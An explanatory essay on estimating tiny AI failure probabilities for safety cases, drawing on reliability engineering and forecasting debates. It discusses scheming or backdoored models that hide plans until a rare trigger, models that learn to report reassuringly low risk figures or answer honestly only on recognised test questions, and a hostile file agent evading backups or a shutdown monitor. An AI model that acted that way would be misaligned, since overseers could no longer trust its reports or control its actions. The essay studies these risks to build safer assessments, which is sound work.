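A former researcher at the Center argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that good estimates may be impossible for the models that matter. The essay's example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the researcher sees no method for adding up their probabilities.

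The network may not contain all the information needed to estimate how often it will fail. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. Multiplying the three rates gives eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, so the real rate could be far higher. Studying the model's weights may not reveal this correlation, because it depends on the users.

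The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates are not feasible in general, and illustrates this with logical formulas. One example is a formula with 100 conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight possible settings of three yes-or-no variables. For a randomly generated formula of this kind, the average chance that a random setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. That figure could be badly wrong for a formula selected because it was easy to satisfy. Training selects a network in much the same way, so treating a trained network as random would also give a bad estimate.

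The Center answers that an estimate needs to use whatever information the model, or the process that trained it, already contains, but doesn't need to be accurate in an absolute sense. If a model deliberately waits for an opportunity to cause harm, something in the network must represent that plan, and a good method would take it into account. Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that, given the record of how training selected the weights, calculation can match any other way of estimating. They call this bold because it would mean someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

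After a year at the Center, the former researcher still found it unclear what it means for an estimate to use everything the training process "knows". If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model internally assigns to having a chance to strike, the difficulty is getting at information the model is hiding, and following probabilities through the layers doesn't obviously help. The essay also describes a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Those factors would be astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that people can construct today, so even a perfect estimate on those inputs would look reassuring.

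The essay's list of results doesn't include Wu and colleagues' networks, which show that calculation can beat sampling at least in a favourable case. This result doesn't answer the essay's main objection, because Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. The Center's answer also sets an easier goal, which is to notice when a model plans to cause harm. That would be extremely valuable, but it wouldn't tell a developer whether accidental failures happen once in a thousand queries or once in a million.

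## Using a tiny probability in a safety case

Suppose a developer has arrived at a failure probability of one in a million and wants to use it to justify a release. Whether the figure came from sampling, extrapolation or a model's own statement, some argument stands behind it, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the chance of disaster *if the calculation is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

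P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the claimed probability is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 91,000. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the possible mistake. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would hardly change the total.

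A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also put the rate of dosing errors in hospitals at 1–2%, although the staff have every reason to get the arithmetic right. Another of their examples is a physics paper that argued, in about 30 steps, that the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did turn out to have a gap, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived so far, but nobody could have observed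 anything else.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. It is hard to imagine an argument reliable enough to support that number.

### How much depends on a guess

The obvious objection is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is in the case where the best available argument about it is wrong. With a claimed probability of one in a million and a 1% chance of a flaw, the guess matters a great deal:

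| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The formula shows what the developer still has to argue, though it can't supply a better number than the developer's. The overall chance can't be lower than P(X | not A) × P(not A), so anyone who accepts a 1% chance that the main argument fails, but claims an overall risk of two in a million, must give a reason to think the risk would be only around one in 10,000 if it did fail. Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument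 for a figure that low.

A mistake could have made the original number too high or too low. Either error could be large for a 30% chance of rain, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. The formula doesn't make every small probability suspect. Lotteries, for example, work even though they depend on probabilities below one in a million.

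A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. For an AI system, though, two estimates of a failure rate often use the same test prompts and the same model to judge the answers, so a fault in the prompts or the judge model would undermine both estimates.

### What engineers learned from testing software

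Safety engineers were arguing about such small probabilities long before language models existed. A common requirement for aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this requirement isn't excessive. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

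However, testing can't establish a probability this small. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion for tests without failures. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

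They went through the other kinds of evidence and found that each ran out early:

- **Fixing faults as they appear.** The common faults go first, so later improvements take longer. In one project, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. A bad fix can also make things worse.
- **A good development process.** If a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds in the eleventh is 11/12.
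- **Several versions by separate teams.** They tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
- **Mathematical proof.** It applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the real world.

Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a developer can run millions of queries in parallel. This makes it feasible to run the three million failure-free queries needed for a limit of one in a million. In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible for other software too. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, including those about the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result is a failure. For a language model, the oracle is often another language model. If it misses a tenth of failures at random,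 the true limit is only slightly higher than the reported one, but if it always misses one kind of failure, three million clean results set no limit on that kind.

The pair said that the lowest failure probability anyone can claim for software depends on the system and the evidence. They were replying to writers who had attributed to them a fixed limit of about one in 10,000 or 100,000, which they said they had never proposed.

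### Turning confidence into a bound

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an expert can safely claim when they are sure of only one thing, such as being 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in a million. Call the claimed limit y and the doubt x. In the worst case, the system's failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and it always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next trial is then

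x + y − xy.

This is the formula from Ord and colleagues with P(X | not A) set to 1. If P(not A) is 1%, then P(X) is just over 1%, however small y is.

Clean trials improve this bound quickly. If the system were far worse than claimed, the trials would probably have revealed it, and if it were only slightly worse, the mistake would do little harm. Here is the worst case for an expert who starts out 99% confident in "below one in a million":

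| Trials without a failure | Highest possible chance of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 730,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 890,000 |

On their own, 10,000 clean trials support a limit of only about one in 3,300. Any stronger claim rests mostly on the expert's 99% confidence, so that confidence needs a good justification. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the oracle has to judge them correctly. More trials of the same kind don't reduce the expert's doubt about either condition.

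*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the worst-case assumption for one claim, such as surviving the next trial, may not be the worst case for another. Small departures from independence between trials can also change the results significantly. A driverless car's monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real hazard, but some records show only that it failed, not which error it made. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

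*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this tradition to the cyberattack template described earlier. It examined the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Seven separate judgements support that claim, so 95% confidence in it would require about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and the claim is only a small part of the whole case.

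The gap is much larger for a tiny probability. If any flaw could mean disaster, each of the seven judgements would need a doubt of about one in seven million to keep the total below one in a million. The method exaggerates the doubt somewhat because it treats the judgements as independent and all necessary, so a more thorough case with more steps gets a lower score.

Barrett and colleagues also propose having language models take the role of the experts who supply these confidence figures. That would make the process easier to repeat, but the safety case would depend on models' stated probabilities a second time.

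The British nuclear industry dealt with this problem at the Sizewell B reactor by relaxing the reliability requirement for the software that shuts the reactor down. The original plan required the software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but according to Bishop and colleagues, the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware system. Later testing supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

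### Can anyone be good at forecasting the unprecedented?

A shutdown system can be tested, but human extinction caused by AI would be a one-off event, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no sound basis for giving it a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. AI extinction has no comparable record and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Even after months of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

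Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but the second never reports one below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

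Those figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events rarer than 1%. Cruder errors take even fewer questions to catch. If someone gives 1% to independent events that are really one in a million, the outcomes of 300 questions will favor the true probability over theirs by about 20 to 1.

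We can therefore detect overestimates of rare events when there are enough similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that success at forecasting elections or share prices wouldn't show skill at forecasting extinction. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who defend forecasting, partly agree. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, they concede that the benefits of their training methods probably fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what probability this happens. Their own successes came from questions about events that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely.

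But a policymaker who rejects the numbers still has to make a decision. Tetlock and colleagues argue that precaution also depends on unstated probabilities, because otherwise anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, rough expert estimates are the only evidence available.

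Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of risks and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why such policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that if the forecasts are too uncertain to use, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase the danger.

The essay places the burden of proof on people who would restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate. In a safety case, the developer relies on a low estimate. By the same standard, a developer who puts the chance of an unprecedented disaster at one in a million should explain to the public where the figure came from.

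### When a reassuring answer pays

A model's best estimate may be wrong, but the model might also learn to report a probability lower than that estimate, because developers train assistants on several rewards at once and people may prefer reassuring answers.

Under the Brier score, reporting one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand increases the average penalty by about a millionth of a point. If the lower, more reassuring number increases the average reward from other parts of training by more than that, training favors the false report. A one-point bonus would be enough even if the lower number led to it in only one extra case per 100,000.

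The log score resists this better, but not at the smallest probabilities. Suppose a model earns an extra 0.00023 points each time it lowers its stated probability tenfold, and it can't go below one in a million. If q is the true probability, the best report under the log score is about q − 0.0001:

| True probability | Best report, log score | Best report, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | 9.95% |
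| 1% | 0.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under the Brier score, the model maximizes its reward by reporting the minimum for every probability below about 3%, and its forecasts of common events would still look excellent. Under the log score, giving the forecast score a thousand times as much weight would remove most of the error, although the model would still report a true probability of two in a million about 5% too low. The table assumes a model that maximizes its reward perfectly, which real training may not produce.

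Honest error and misreporting can produce the same wrong number, but they should leave different patterns across questions. A model that has learned to reassure will give lower numbers when the answer affects a release than when the same risk belongs to an invented company, while errors caused by missing information will occur whether or not anyone benefits.

Testers can include questions that have reference probabilities without telling the model which ones they are. If the model's answers are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, averaging over 50 such questions lets testers estimate any overall bias to within a factor of about 1.4, which is enough to detect a consistent tenfold understatement. However, a model that can recognise these questions could be honest only on those.

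Related answers should also be consistent. A failure rate of one in a million per query implies about one in a thousand for a thousand independent queries, and the probabilities of failures that can't happen together should add up to the probability that any one of them happens. This check catches a model that distorts only the main figure, but not one that halves every small probability.

Finally, testers can compare the stated probability with direct estimates from sampling or extrapolation, at least for failures those methods can reach. AISI lists it as an open problem whether AI systems contain enough information for someone to construct the situations in which they would behave maliciously. A solution would let testers stage cases that they currently can't.

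### A worked safety argument

In this invented example, the AI agent discussed earlier manages a company's files. The company will accept a one in 1,000 chance per year that the agent permanently destroys an important record. The agent handles 100,000 deletion requests a year, and the company keeps backups that the agent can't change.

**Ordinary mistakes.** The company has run 30,000 realistic trials without a wrong deletion. By the rule of three, that allows a rate of up to one in 10,000, or ten wrong deletions a year. The backups worked in all of 3,000 trial restorations, so they fail at most about once in 1,000 times. Together these limits allow a yearly risk of

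10 × 1/1,000 = 1%,

which is ten times too high.

A stated probability could close the gap. Suppose the agent puts its rate of wrong deletions at one in ten million. The company has also asked it 300 hidden questions about similar tasks, and the reference probability was never more than ten times the stated one. By the rule of three again, at most about 1% of such answers are that far off, which gives 99% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million. Adding the 30,000 clean trials, as in the table based on Bishop and colleagues' formula, gives a worst case of 1.12 in a million. The yearly risk from ordinary mistakes is then

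100,000 × 0.00000112 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.0001.

The hidden questions are the hard part because their reference probabilities must be as small as the one the company claims. So far, researchers have checked estimates for whole answers against direct counts only down to probabilities of a few in 100,000. For now, the company would have to use simulated tasks simple enough to run many millions of times, and argue that the agent's accuracy on them carries over to real tasks.

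**Hostile cases.** An attacker might trick the agent into deleting records, or the agent itself might be trying to do damage. Neither the stated probability nor the clean trials apply in these cases, so the company needs a bound that holds even if the agent deletes the wrong file whenever it can. The company sets up a simple program that shuts the agent down after ten wrong deletions in a year. If the agent can't tell which backups are faulty, and each has a 1/1,000 chance of being faulty, the risk is at most 10 × 1/1,000, or 1%.

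**Doubt about the argument.** Let A now mean that the case is an ordinary one and the reasoning about it is sound. Suppose reviewers agree that the chance of "not A" is at most 5%, and that in such a case there is at most a 0.5% chance that the agent can get round the backups or the shutdown after all. Counting that as certain disaster, the total is at most

0.0001 + 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 0.00086,

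which is just within the limit.

| Claim | Support | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deletion requests | Count from logs | 100,000 a year |
| Wrong deletion on an ordinary request | Stated probability, with hidden questions and clean trials | 1.12 in a million |
| Backup fails when needed | Bound from testing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong deletions by a hostile agent | Bound from the shutdown program | 10 a year |
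| The ordinary argument doesn't apply | Bound from reviewers' judgement | 5% |
| A hostile agent gets round the safeguards | Bound from inspection and judgement | 0.5% |

Only one of the six claims uses a probability that the agent stated. Reviewers can reasonably argue over whether 5% and 0.5% are high enough, but they would have little basis for choosing between one in a million and one in ten million as the chance that the agent is hostile. Without the backups and the shutdown program, a 5% chance of a hostile case could mean a 5% chance of losing the records, no matter how low a failure rate the agent stated.
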